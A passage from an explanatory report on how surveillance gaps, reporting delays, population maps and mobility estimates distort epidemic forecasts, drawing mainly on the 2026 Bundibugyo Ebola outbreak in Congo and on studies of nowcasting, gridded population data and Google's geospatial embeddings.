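Suppose infections double every ten days while detection rises from 10% to 30% over 20 days. Infections rise fourfold and the detected share rises threefold, so reports rise twelvefold. The daily growth rate of reports is 0.069 from infections plus 0.055 from better detection, or 0.124 in total, so infections seem to double every 5.6 days. A forecaster who extends this trend will predict another twelvefold rise in reports over the next 20 days. If detection stays at 30%, reports will rise only fourfold, and the forecast will be three times too high.

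The start of testing for the right virus probably inflated the early growth in Congo's case counts in this way. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, fitted a growth curve to five totals of confirmed cases over 12 days in May and got a doubling time of 3.4 days, which they present only as a description of the counts. If infections were really doubling every ten days, the share of infections being confirmed would have had to rise about fivefold in those 12 days to produce the same curve.

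Laboratories at full capacity cause the opposite error. If a laboratory can run 50 tests a day and 20% of samples are positive, it will report ten cases a day whether it receives 50 samples or 200. Reported cases stay flat while infections keep doubling, and the only sign of the problem is the growing backlog of untested samples.

By 27 May, Congolese teams had collected 774 samples, of which 126 were still awaiting analysis. The laboratory in Ituri analysed only 3 of the 73 samples it received that day. Confirmed cases had been doubling every 3.6 days, but rose only from 105 on 24 May to 125 on 27 May, a doubling time of 12 days. If the waiting samples were positive as often as the analysed ones (19.3%), they contained another 24 cases. Adding these would cut the doubling time to six days. This overcorrects if some of the samples were already waiting on 24 May, but it shows how much a backlog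 can slow the rise in confirmed cases. Akem and Oben warn against reading the slower rise as evidence that the outbreak was under control. A forecaster who receives daily counts of samples collected and tested can at least see when laboratory capacity is limiting the number of confirmed cases.

### Nowcasting with a reporting triangle

To account for recent cases that have not yet been reported, a nowcast needs two dates for each case, usually when symptoms began and when the case was reported. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the method as completing a "reporting triangle". In the invented example below, each row is a week in which patients fell ill, and the columns show how long their reports took. The oldest row is complete, and each later row has one fewer entry.

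| Week of first symptoms | Reported that week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | Total so far | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 12 | | 54 | 60 |
| 3 | 32 | 24 | | | 56 | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | | | | 40 | 100 |

In past weeks, 40% of cases were normally reported in the week they occurred, 70% within one more week and 90% within two. Week 4, the current week, has 40 reports so far, so the estimate is 40 / 0.4 = 100 cases. The nowcast, which uses these corrected figures, shows the epidemic still growing, although the totals so far suggest that it has peaked. Even if 40% is exactly right, the estimate has a 95% range of about 76 to 124 from chance alone.

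The larger danger is that the 40% estimate is wrong. If a backlog cuts the share of cases reported in the first week to 20%, 40 reports represent 200 cases. If a new laboratory raises the share to 60%, they represent about 67, which is fewer than the week before, and a nowcast that still assumes 40% will show growth while the outbreak is shrinking. Moving laboratories closer to patients, as WHO advised in Ituri, would probably cause this second error.

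*Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) describes this as a limitation of earlier methods that had worked for dengue and influenza. The English mpox model was fitted only to the most recent days, which lets the delay change but leaves fewer cases to fit. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) lets the chance of reporting vary by week and by day of the week, and also handles patients with no recorded date of first symptoms. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) uses flexible models to estimate the number of events and the reporting delay together. All of these methods estimate a change in delay mainly from the late reports themselves. On the day the 40 cases come in, the count could equally mean a small outbreak with fast reporting or a large outbreak with slow reporting.

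A simpler option is to ignore recent data until they are complete, but the forecast then reaches less far ahead. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a report of 1 August 2025 whose influenza data ended on 19 July, so its 28-day forecast reached only 15 days past the report. For norovirus in England, *An application of nowcasting methods* found that using the incomplete counts worked better than removing them and forecasting across the gap, if reporting was consistent. Even so, according to *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, most surveillance data that could benefit from a nowcast are still presented uncorrected or without the latest days.

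A nowcast cannot recover cases that never enter the record. *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* tested this in a simulation by deleting a quarter of the outbreaks before they were reported. The nowcast's target was then only 74.9% of the true total, and no method could have recovered the rest from the database. In the first equation, nowcasting corrects d but not a.

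### Backfill, weekends and changed definitions

Health agencies keep adding to and correcting past counts, a process epidemiologists call backfill. Most public databases overwrite the old figures, so the size of the corrections is hard to study. To measure them, Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, repeatedly saved copies of the dengue table that 46 countries and territories in the Americas supply to a regional health agency. A fair test of a forecast also requires such copies, which are called data vintages. For each week, they divided the final count by the count at a given delay. If 90 of an eventual 100 cases have been reported after one week, this reporting factor is 1.11, and multiplying the early count by it gives the corrected figure.

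Counts took 13.9 weeks on average to settle, with the middle half of the values between 3 and 17 weeks. In a few countries the early counts were too high, typically because officials later removed suspected cases that laboratory tests did not confirm. Delays also grew around some public holidays, and they depended more on an outbreak's severity than on its size. A reporting factor learned in a mild season will therefore tend to be too small in a severe one. Susong and colleagues predicted final counts best when they treated each country separately, so borrowing a factor from another country is a last resort. They had only two seasons of data and could not tell whether the delays arose within countries or when countries sent figures to the regional agency.

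*Nowcast-It* notes that health services report very few cases on Saturdays and Sundays, which produces a regular dip in the counts. Weekly totals remove the dip but respond more slowly to real changes. The alternative is to adjust each day's count for that day's usual share of the weekly total. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) does this with fixed weights, and acknowledges that they may fail if testing or reporting changes. For example, if Sunday counts are normally half of what they should be, the correction doubles them, and it will create a false peak every week once a laboratory starts working on Sundays.

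Batch reporting is harder to correct because it is irregular. On 10 August, Congo reported all the cases from the days it had missed. Spreading these cases evenly over the missing days removes the false surge but hides any real trend within the gap. If the model accepts missing values, leaving those days blank and giving the model the total for the whole period is better.

A change of case definition can make an epidemic appear to be ending. On 27 May, Congo had 1,031 suspected or confirmed cases. Its reports then stopped including suspected cases, and on 3 June they listed 381 confirmed cases. Joining the two series would show a 63% fall in the cumulative total, which can only result from a correction or a new definition. The same switch would be much harder to spot in a series of new cases per week. Converting one series into the other is also risky, because confirmed cases made up 12%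 of the combined total on 27 May, but that share was changing as laboratories worked through their samples.

Hu, Han and Liu (2026), in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, added a component to a machine-learning model to keep it from learning these artefacts. The component represents the reporting system, including how often it publishes data and how it revises them. Removing the component raised the average error by 9% on daily COVID-19 counts and by 38% on weekly US influenza admissions, which were revised more heavily. However, the model does not reconstruct the missing reports, and a new outbreak has few past revisions to learn from.

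Another approach is to train on simulated epidemics, for which the true number of infections is known. *Reservoir* (2026) adds detection that improves over time, weekday effects, laboratory batches and shrinking delays to such data, and each can be switched on or off independently. Its simulated laboratories are rather robust, though, with the count dropping by roughly a quarter at twice the load of a very busy day. The Ituri laboratory left 70 of 73 samples unanalysed on the day they arrived, and a model trained on the milder simulated fault might still give wrong estimates when the fault is that severe.

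### The test that missed Bundibugyo virus

In the first weeks of the Congolese outbreak, no cases were confirmed, because the test used in Bunia did not detect Bundibugyo virus. The test, Xpert, detects genetic sequences chosen from the Zaire species, and the two species differ considerably. About 32% of the genetic letters differ in the gene for the virus's surface protein, according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

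Using a test that covers the whole virus family, the national laboratory in Kinshasa found an Ebola virus other than Zaire in 8 of 13 samples on 14 May. Sequencing then identified Bundibugyo. The government declared the outbreak within a day, but 20 days had passed since the earliest documented symptoms, long enough for an outbreak that doubles every ten days to quadruple. The virus had probably been spreading for longer. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, cite genetic evidence of at least a month and a half of transmission.

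No correction based on confirmed cases could have revealed this, because scaling up zero cases still gives zero. The 20 negative results also should not have changed anyone's estimate of the chance of Bundibugyo, because a test that cannot detect a virus will be negative whether or not the patient has it. Recording those results as "not Ebola" in a dataset could do harm, since a model would learn that the area was free of the disease. The record should name the test and the species it covers.

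The remaining evidence was a cluster of unexplained deaths, but such clusters are fairly common in the region. Bhadelia and colleagues list four others from March and April 2026, in North Kivu, Kasaï, Burundi and South Sudan, none with a publicly confirmed cause. The largest, in Burundi, involved 35 people and five deaths, and samples tested negative for more than 200 pathogens. None of the four has been proven to be connected with the outbreak. A system that flagged every unexplained cluster as possible Ebola would produce many false alarms, so the practical remedy is to send samples from these clusters for broader testing sooner.

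### Estimating hidden cases from cases found abroad

Infected travellers who turn up in another country give a rough idea of how many infected people stayed at home. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, used this formula:

total cases = cases detected abroad / (daily probability of travel × detection window)

The detection window is the time between infection and detection, during which an infected person might cross the border. Border posts counted 1,871 people a day entering Uganda from Ituri, which has 4,392,200 residents, so the daily probability of travel was 0.043%. Over a 15-day window, each infected person therefore had a 0.64% chance of becoming one of Uganda's cases. Uganda had confirmed two such cases by 20 May, which implies 313 cases in Congo. The 95% interval was wide, from 39 to 870, because the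 estimate relies on only two cases. Shortening the window to ten days raised the estimate to 470.

The researchers also estimated cases from deaths. About 33% of patients died in earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, so 131 suspected deaths would imply about 400 cases in an outbreak that had ended. In a growing outbreak, many patients fell ill too recently to have died. With a doubling time of 14 days and an average of 11 days from symptoms to death, the estimate has to be multiplied by 1.7, which gives 678 cases. Its accuracy depends on the count of deaths. Akem and Oben noticed that the national report for 23 May gave 119 suspected deaths on its cover, while the figures for individual health zones added up to 220.

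Together, the two methods gave an estimated 400 to 900 cases by 20 May. In a version published in June, McCabe and colleagues estimated about 280 to 2,520 cases by 27 May. They saw the broad agreement between the methods as evidence that many cases were going undetected, though this evidence is modest because ranges this wide overlap easily. They also warned that at least two of the three people known by then to be imported cases had travelled to Uganda for treatment.

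*Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic* (Kim, Mills and Donnelly, *Nature Health*, 2026) examines two assumptions behind the formula. One is that infected travellers stay abroad long enough for doctors there to detect them. This is reasonable for airline passengers, but in border surveys from March 2020, 64.7% of trips from Ituri and North Kivu to Uganda lasted less than a day, 25.9% between a day and a week, and only 9.4% longer. Most infected visitors would have gone home before anyone diagnosed them.

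Kim and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of detection separately for each length of trip and took a weighted average:

total cases = exported cases / (daily probability of travel × average detection window over all trips)

This is a simplified form of their calculation, which also lets the time from infection to detection vary between patients. A half-day trip gives a window of half a day, a four-day trip gives four days, and a long stay gives the full 15 or so. The weighted average is 0.647 × 0.5 + 0.259 × 4 + 0.094 × 15, or about 2.8 days. Replacing 15 days with 2.8 makes the estimate more than five times as large.

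The other assumption is that infection does not affect the decision to travel. All 15 imported cases that Uganda had confirmed by 21 June were Congolese who had come for medical care. A person with Ebola disease who is seeking care is far more likely to cross the border than an average resident, so each such case represents fewer infections at home than the formula implies. The researchers had no estimate of how much more likely, and they excluded these patients, which left no exported cases. The formula then gives an estimate of zero, which is plainly wrong, but the upper limit is still useful. If the number of infections had been far above that limit, at least one infected person would probably have appeared among the ordinary travellers.

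| Assumptions (Ituri only, median of 15 days from infection to detection) | Exported cases | Estimated cases in Congo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips are long | 3 | 460 | 114–1,193 |
| Observed trip lengths | 3 | 2,515 | 626–6,523 |
| All trips are long, patients seeking care excluded | 0 | 0 | 0–294 |
| Observed trip lengths, patients seeking care excluded | 0 | 0 | 0–1,610 |

The upper limit of 1,610 assumes that infected people make ordinary trips as often as everyone else, but those who feel ill may not. If they travel half as often, the limit doubles. The limit is also proportional to the population from which the travellers come, and people near the border surely cross it more than those far away. The border officially closed in May, according to Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* (2026), so the limit applies best to the early weeks. After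 the closure, an absence of infected travellers was weaker evidence of a small outbreak. Epistorm's estimate for May also relied on exported cases, so the reasons for travel matter there too.

The method gives forecasters a plausible range of starting sizes, but no single value they can trust. It makes sense to run the model from several sizes, perhaps from 300 to 2,500 cases in late May, and see whether the decision would change.

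### Other ways to check the count

Several other measurements can reveal missed cases, and each corrects a different part of the problem.

| Measurement | What it can correct | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Serological survey (testing blood for antibodies) | The overall level of ascertainment | When people caught the virus, and how many died of it |
| Test positivity (the share of tests that are positive) | Changes in the number of tests | Changes in who gets a test |
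| Hospital admissions | Changes in the testing of mild cases | Patients who avoid hospital or cannot reach one |
| Wastewater | Changes in testing and in the use of clinics | How many people a given concentration represents |

A serological survey is the most direct way to measure ascertainment, but its results come late because antibodies take time to develop. It is also less reliable when infections are rare. If one resident in a thousand has had the virus and the test wrongly flags 1% of the others, there will be about ten false positives for every true one. Surveying health workers and patients' families, among whom infection is more common, would reduce this problem but would not represent the whole population.

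Test positivity requires no extra data collection, provided that laboratories publish their negative results. When confirmed cases rise only because teams are testing more people, positivity usually falls. If it holds steady while the number of tests increases, infections are probably increasing too. A fall is harder to interpret. On one early day in the Congolese outbreak, 18 of 27 samples were positive, compared with 19.3% of all samples analysed by 27 May. Over the same period, surveillance teams had begun to follow up weaker leads. They judged 53 of 64 alerts to be consistent with Ebola on 18 May, but only 51 of 118 on 27 May. The lower positivity may therefore reflect a broader search rather than a shrinking outbreak.

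Hospital admissions work well for tracking spread when severely ill people reliably go to hospital. CDC uses them to track the reproduction number of influenza, according to *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*. In Ituri, fear of infection kept people away. Outpatient attendance at Bunia's main hospital fell sharply in early June, according to the 2026 review by Zhang and colleagues. Of the 720 deaths WHO counted in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres. An accurate forecast of admissions there could therefore still miss most of the people who were dying.

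Death counts can also be used to estimate how many cases are missed. In August, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said that experts believed surveillance was detecting only 30–40% of cases, partly because Bundibugyo causes milder symptoms than Zaire (Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*). By 17 November, WHO had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths. If the virus kills 33% of patients, as in earlier outbreaks, those deaths imply about 17,000 cases, of which surveillance had confirmed roughly two thirds. If surveillance had instead detected 35% of cases, there would have been about 33,000, and the recorded deaths would be only 17% of them. Detection may have improved after August, many deaths may have gone unrecorded, or the virus may be less deadly than earlier outbreaks suggested. A serological survey in a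 few badly affected health zones would help distinguish these explanations.

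## Counting who lives where

Modellers also need the number of residents in each place to turn an estimate of infections into a forecast. They use it to calculate incidence per person, work out how many people can still catch the virus, and often predict travel. A census gives the number directly, but only for whole districts and only on one date. Congo's last census was in 1984. Modellers therefore usually rely on gridded population maps, which are divided into small squares called cells.

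### From a census or a survey to a grid

Most map makers work from the top down, spreading each district's census total over its cells. They use other data to judge where people probably live, because equal shares would give a forest cell as many people as a town cell. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, trains a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees) to predict the population density of districts from data such as night-time lights, building density, roads and land cover. The model then predicts a density for every cell, and WorldPop scales the predictions so that the cells in each district add up to the census total. If a district has 60,000 people and three inhabited cells with predicted densities in the ratio 1:2:3, the cells receive 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 people.

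Because of the scaling, an error in the census total spreads to every cell in the district. If the total is right, any people missing from one cell have been assigned to other cells. The model is also trained on districts but makes predictions for cells, and Thomson, Leasure and colleagues (2022) traced some of WorldPop's errors to this mismatch. A slum with 50,000 people per square kilometre may lie in a district that averages 5,000, so the training data contain no example as dense as the slum.

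The bottom-up method estimates population without a census. Surveyors visit a sample of small areas and count everyone there. Analysts compare the counts with the buildings visible in satellite images, estimate the number of people per building for each type of settlement, and apply those estimates to places nobody visited. If the sampled villages have 1,000 buildings and 5,200 residents, an unvisited village with 80 buildings gets an estimate of 416. GRID3, an international mapping programme that includes WorldPop as a partner, has used this approach in Congo. The method works less well where surveyors can't safely go, and it counts abandoned houses as occupied.

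| Map | How it places people | Cell size | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | Census totals, spread by a random forest using many satellite and map layers | About 100 m | 2000–2020, yearly |
| GRID3 | Small surveys and building outlines, where there is no recent census | About 100 m | Varies by country |
| LandScan (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) | Census totals, spread to represent an average over day and night | About 1 km | 2000–2020 |
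| GHS-POP (European Commission) | Census totals, spread in proportion to the volume of buildings | About 100 m | 1975–2030, every five years |
| Meta | Census totals, spread over buildings that software finds in satellite images | About 30 m | 2015 |

Except for GRID3, the cell sizes and years come from *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025), which lists those available in mid-2023. The mapmakers project older counts forward, so a map for 2020 or 2030 does not imply a census in that year.

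A population map can have small cells and locate buildings well but still be wrong about how many people live in them. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) reports that Meta's method detected 84% of the built-up area in a rural test region, compared with 4% for the European settlement layer. However, Láng-Ritter and colleagues cite a later study in which Meta's map gave lower rural populations than WorldPop or LandScan did.

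Errors in individual cells often cancel out over a larger area. *Assessing the Quality of Gridded Population Data* (2020) compared WorldPop with official figures for deprived urban areas and found its total only 5.9% too low, at 2.04 million people instead of 2.16 million. Yet WorldPop's estimate was within 20% of the official figure for only 67% of the individual areas, and it was more than double the official figure for about 9%. Other errors follow a pattern and do not cancel. In Mexican cities, according to *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025), GHS-POP puts too many people in the centre and too few on the outskirts, probably because it allocates people by building volume, which includes offices and shops. A forecaster using it would overestimate incidence on the outskirts even with perfect case data.

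### The dispute over missing rural people

Population maps are hard to check because the best count to compare them with is usually the census used to make them. Láng-Ritter and colleagues instead used independent counts from large dams, whose builders have to count the people they move. They obtained these counts for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries. They laid the outline of each reservoir over population maps from five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the residents inside. They raised each total by 23% because satellite outlines often show reservoirs that are only partly full.

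All five maps in the study undercounted the people in these areas. WorldPop missed 53% of them, LandScan 68% and GHS-POP 84%, while two older maps, GPW and GRUMP, missed 65% and 67%. WorldPop's shortfall narrowed from about 80% on its maps for 2000 to 32% on those for 2010, the last year the researchers could check. The researchers suspected that censuses had missed many rural people. Some newspapers reported that the world might have billions more people than previously thought.

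The map makers Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2025) disagreed, replying that their models treat lakes and reservoirs as permanent. If a dam flooded a valley in 2008, a map for 2000 may already show water there, and the model will place the valley's residents in neighbouring cells but still count them in the total. The team estimated that such errors affect less than 2% of the world's rural population. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that the differences between the maps largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. That supports the explanation but can't rule out missing people, because maps based on the same census would share any undercount in it.

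Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) raised further objections in *Billions uncounted?*. The Brombachsee reservoir in Germany took almost 30 years to build, and the authorities bought out the residents early. Many had already left by the year of the map, so the map was right to omit them. Another German reservoir, the Rothsee, displaced only about 13 people, so an estimate of seven looks like a large percentage error. The second objection weakens the study's figure for Germany but hardly affects the global one, which divides the total shortfall by the total number of people moved.

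The objection about China is more serious, because China supplied 203 of the 307 areas. Without them, GRUMP's shortfall fell from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's rose from 53% to 71%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had recommended WorldPop for global work because its shortfall was the smallest, but that ranking evidently depends on the sample. They acknowledge that their areas do not statistically represent the rural world. A later note on Aalto University's press release, *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates*, adds that the study does not estimate the world total and that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

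The study therefore gives good reason to distrust population counts for single grid cells in rural valleys, but little reason to double every rural population. As with misplaced cases, placing people five kilometres from where they live matters little on a map of health zones, but it can make a village appear uninhabited on a one-kilometre grid.

### People who have moved since the count

When a census is old, map makers have to assume a growth rate to estimate the current population. A Congolese town that had 100,000 residents in 1984 would have about 282,000 in 2026 if it grew by 2.5% a year and 346,000 if it grew by 3%, so half a percentage point changes the estimate by more than a fifth. Growth varies much more than that between actual towns, because some gained a mine or a road and others lost their residents to war.

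Displacement can make a recent population map wrong within days. By August, about one million people had been displaced in Ituri, equal to 23% of the population researchers had assumed for the province. To correct a map, a modeller must add displaced people where they are staying and subtract them from the places they left. Aid agencies usually know the size of a camp better than where everyone in it came from. If the modeller only adds, the map counts those people twice, and the villages they fled will seem to have a low incidence because few people are left to fall ill.

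Seasonal workers cause a similar problem. A census may count a gold miner in his home village although he spends half the year at a mine. If a mining camp has 1,000 permanent residents and 3,000 seasonal workers, and the census counts only the residents, the camp's apparent incidence will be four times too high while the workers are there. One population figure per year can't represent both seasons, so it is better to use separate figures for the months when the mine is busy.

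Populations also shift between day and night. Most maps place people where they sleep, whereas LandScan averages over 24 hours and so places some of them in markets and offices. A night-time map suits a disease that spreads mainly within households, and a daytime map may be better for influenza in schools and workplaces. The map also has to match where cases are recorded. Using a daytime population to calculate infection rates from cases recorded by home address would make a business district look safer than it is and a suburb look more dangerous.

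### How a wrong head count changes a forecast

Suppose a map gives a cell 5,000 residents when it really has 10,000. So far 2,000 residents have caught a virus, of whom 100 are still infectious and the rest are immune. The modeller predicts travel with a gravity model, in which trips between two places rise with their populations and fall with distance. If the exponent on population is 1, halving the cell's population halves the predicted trips between it and any other place.

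| Quantity | Using the map | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Infectious people per 1,000 residents | 20 | 10 |
| Residents who can still catch the virus | 3,000 (60%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| Re, if R0 is 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Daily trips to a nearby town | 100 | 200 |
| Infectious travellers to that town per day | 2 | 2 |

The model predicts that the outbreak will shrink because few people appear to be left to infect, when it is actually still growing. This error matters most for diseases that infect a large share of the population. In the Ebola outbreak, almost everyone was still susceptible, so a wrong population count would have had little effect in this way.

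The last row is correct only because two errors cancel. The map doubles the estimated share of residents who are infectious and halves the estimated number who travel. If the modeller replaced the gravity model with an accurate count of 200 trips from phone records, the forecast would have four infectious travellers a day, twice the true number. Better travel data can make a forecast worse if the population figure is still wrong.

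If a map shows only half of a cell's population, the gravity model also halves the number of visitors from infected places, so the cell ranks too low in an arrival forecast. As with uneven surveillance, the ranking suffers when errors differ between places, and maps are more likely to undercount rural cells than towns. Running the forecast with two different population maps shows whether the ranking changes with the map. Even a perfect count would not be enough to forecast arrivals, because population size alone did not predict where Ebola would arrive in Congo.

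### Describing a place without counting its residents

Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model provides an alternative kind of population data. A foundation model is trained once on broad data so that others can use it for many tasks. This one gives each place an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the place and what people do there.

Agarwal, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model*, built the first version for US postal codes and counties. They used the frequency of 1,000 popular web searches, the number of places in each of 1,192 categories on Google Maps, how busy those places were, and the local weather and air quality. The model compresses these measurements into 330 numbers, then reconstructs the original measurements from them. Training, which requires no disease records, adjusts the model until the reconstructions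 are close, so similar places end up with similar numbers.

The first version was a graph neural network, which combined each place's data with information from nearby places and from places with similar searches. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that processes each place separately. With either version, a forecaster adds the embedding to an ordinary statistical or machine-learning model alongside past case counts. The individual numbers in the embedding have no clear meaning, and none is a head count, so a mechanistic model that depends on the number of people still susceptible also needs a population map.

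The embeddings can help to make that map. Zhang, Cleary and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale*, compared them with 23 standard measurements such as lights and building density. They scored the estimates by R², the share of the variation between places that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. With a random forest, the embeddings scored 0.76 in US postal areas against 0.67 for the standard measurements, and 0.19 against 0.13 in Nigeria. When the researchers merged the postal areas into counties, the standard measurements did better, scoring 0.75 against 0.66 for the embeddings. Embeddings made for one set of boundaries may therefore work poorly for another.

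The team came from WorldPop and the University of Liverpool and included no Google authors. Google's own tests also show a weakness in Nigeria, where *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) reports an R² of 0.52 for population density, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 in 16 other countries. Sparse internet use is a likely reason, and it would be a problem in Congo too.

### What the embeddings add to health predictions

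*Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data* (Metz, Haggard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in Malawi led by the consultancy Cooper/Smith. The study had several Google co-authors and funding from Google's charitable arm. The researchers tried to predict 15 health and population indicators for clinic catchment areas whose values they had withheld from the models. Models using embeddings beat two methods of interpolating from neighbouring areas on 13 of the 15, counting embeddings from satellite images and phone records as well as from Google's population model. Combining all three gave an R² of 0.57 for new HIV cases and 0.47 for child vaccinations, but only 0.04 for the tuberculosis case rate.

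The interpolation methods used for comparison performed poorly, with an average R² of about 0.1. Some of the accuracy on case counts also came from predicting which areas had more people. *Actionable Intelligence* (World Health Summit, 2026), a commentary by a Google author, linked the Malawi result to predicting disease outbreaks. The study filled gaps in past clinic data and did not test outbreak prediction.

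The published figures for dengue in Brazil come from Google's *Earth AI* paper, which credits them to a University of Oxford study still in preparation. Adding the embeddings to TimesFM, Google's general forecasting model, raised R² from 0.500 to 0.686 for forecasts six months ahead and from 0.456 to 0.656 for twelve months. The commentary's claim of a 44% increase in accuracy evidently comes from the twelve-month gain, since 0.656 is 44% more than 0.456, but this doesn't mean that error fell by 44%. The gains were largest for TimesFM, which started from a low score. A combination of several models reached 0.849 without the embeddings and 0.901 with them, although Bell and colleagues do not give the forecast horizon for these scores.

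Results from Mexico make the long-range gain less convincing. Muslim and colleagues, from Google and outside institutions, forecast dengue in about 2,450 municipalities, again with TimesFM. The embeddings improved the average forecast one month ahead but gave no reliable gain at three or six months. Even at one month, forecasts improved in only 48% of municipalities, though the improvements were larger than the losses. The gains were concentrated in places where dengue was active in the month being forecast, which a health official could not have known in advance. The forecasts went back to January 2020 but used embeddings from October 2023, so the earlier forecasts drew on later information. Repeating the test with embeddings from October 2025 gave almost the same result, which suggests that the embeddings mostly capture lasting features of a place.

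Two projects concern measles vaccination in the United States. Researchers at Mount Sinai, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard used the embeddings to turn county estimates of coverage into estimates for postal areas. Google's paper also lists this work as in preparation, and reports the finer resolution but no measure of accuracy. Matias and Howell (2026), in *How Google Earth AI’s planetary intelligence is supporting global public health*, write that the areas of low coverage match recent outbreaks, but give no figures.

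In the other project, Muslim and colleagues tested whether data from nearby parts of Canada would improve estimates for 146 US counties close to the border. R² rose from 0.159 to 0.216, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The target values were themselves a model's estimates, based on an online survey, so the test does not show how close the predictions were to the number of children actually vaccinated.

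The most relevant test for Ebola forecasting was on cholera in Congo, and it had a cleaner design. Muslim and colleagues built the embeddings and trained the forecasting model on data from before November 2023, then tested it on the following 89 weeks in 403 health zones. They defined an emergence as a rise from a quiet week to at least 100 suspected cases within three weeks. Each week the model listed the five zones it judged most at risk. In forecasts eight weeks ahead, an average of 1.78 of the five zones had an emergence when the model used only past cases, compared with 2.10 when it also used the embeddings. The embeddings also improved forecasts four weeks ahead, but not one or two weeks ahead.

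The improvement is useful but smaller than Google's publicity suggests. Matias and Howell report that cholera forecasts became more than 35% more accurate, but they compared a combination of TimesFM, embeddings and weather data with unspecified standard models, so it is unclear how much the embeddings contributed. The test in health zones also had a weakness, because the surveillance records did not distinguish a week without cases from a week without a report, and the researchers treated both as zero.

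The gains were largest in the 15 zones where cholera is always present, but forecasts of a new virus would have no such history to use. The embeddings also stayed fixed during the test, so they could not reflect people fleeing from one zone to another. Google can update them monthly, and Bell and colleagues found that monthly versions improved estimates of emergency visits for influenza and COVID-19 in the United States. In Congo, where about 20% of people use the internet, Muslim and colleagues had to pool six months of searches to get enough data, and many displaced families in Ituri would have moved again in that time.

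## Measuring how people move between places

A virus reaches a new town when an infected person travels there, so an arrival forecast needs an estimate of how many people make the journey. Modellers keep these estimates in an origin–destination matrix, a table with a row for each origin, a column for each destination, and the number of daily travellers in each cell. For the 519 Congolese health zones, the table has 268,842 cells, excluding journeys within a zone. Nobody can count travellers on that many routes, so modellers estimate most of the numbers from something easier to measure.

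### From shared borders to phone records

The simplest input is a list of which districts share a border. The modeller enters 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. Lyu and colleagues used such lists because better movement data are often not public, but found that they seldom improved forecasts. Neighbouring districts get a 1 whether a forest path or a main road connects them, and Bunia and Kinshasa get a 0 although phone records show that people travel between them.

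Travel times can be estimated using only a road map and typical speeds. According to Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?*, public travel-time data identified the Congolese areas at risk with considerable accuracy in the first weeks of the Ebola outbreak. However, travel times don't show how many people make each trip, and people in two villages an hour apart may have little reason to visit each other.

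A gravity model estimates the number of travellers from population and distance:

T_ij = k × m_i^α × n_j^β / d_ij^γ

T_ij is the number of people who travel from place i to place j, m_i and n_j are the two populations, and d_ij is the distance between them. The modeller chooses k, α, β and γ to fit recorded journeys. If γ is 2, doubling the distance cuts travel to a quarter.

In *A universal model for mobility and migration patterns*, Simini, González and colleagues (2011) listed several weaknesses of the gravity model. Fitting it requires past travel data, which are often missing for the regions that interest epidemiologists most. It also ignores the population surrounding the two places. They compared two counties in Utah with two in Alabama that had similar populations and were about as far apart. The gravity model predicted the same number of commuters for both pairs, but the US census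 had recorded 44 in Utah and 6 in Alabama.

In their alternative, the radiation model, people look for work everywhere and take the closest job that is better than any at home. The number of jobs in a place is proportional to its population, which leads to this formula:

T_ij = T_i × m_i × n_j / [(m_i + s_ij) × (m_i + n_j + s_ij)]

Here T_i is the total number of people who leave i, and s_ij is the number who live within the distance d_ij of i, excluding the populations of i and j. Suppose 10,000 people a day leave a town of 400,000, and a town of 50,000 lies 100 kilometres away. If 50,000 other people live within that distance, the formula predicts that 889 travellers will go to the smaller town. If a million other people do, it predicts 99, because most travellers will have found a closer destination. A gravity model would give the same answer in both cases.

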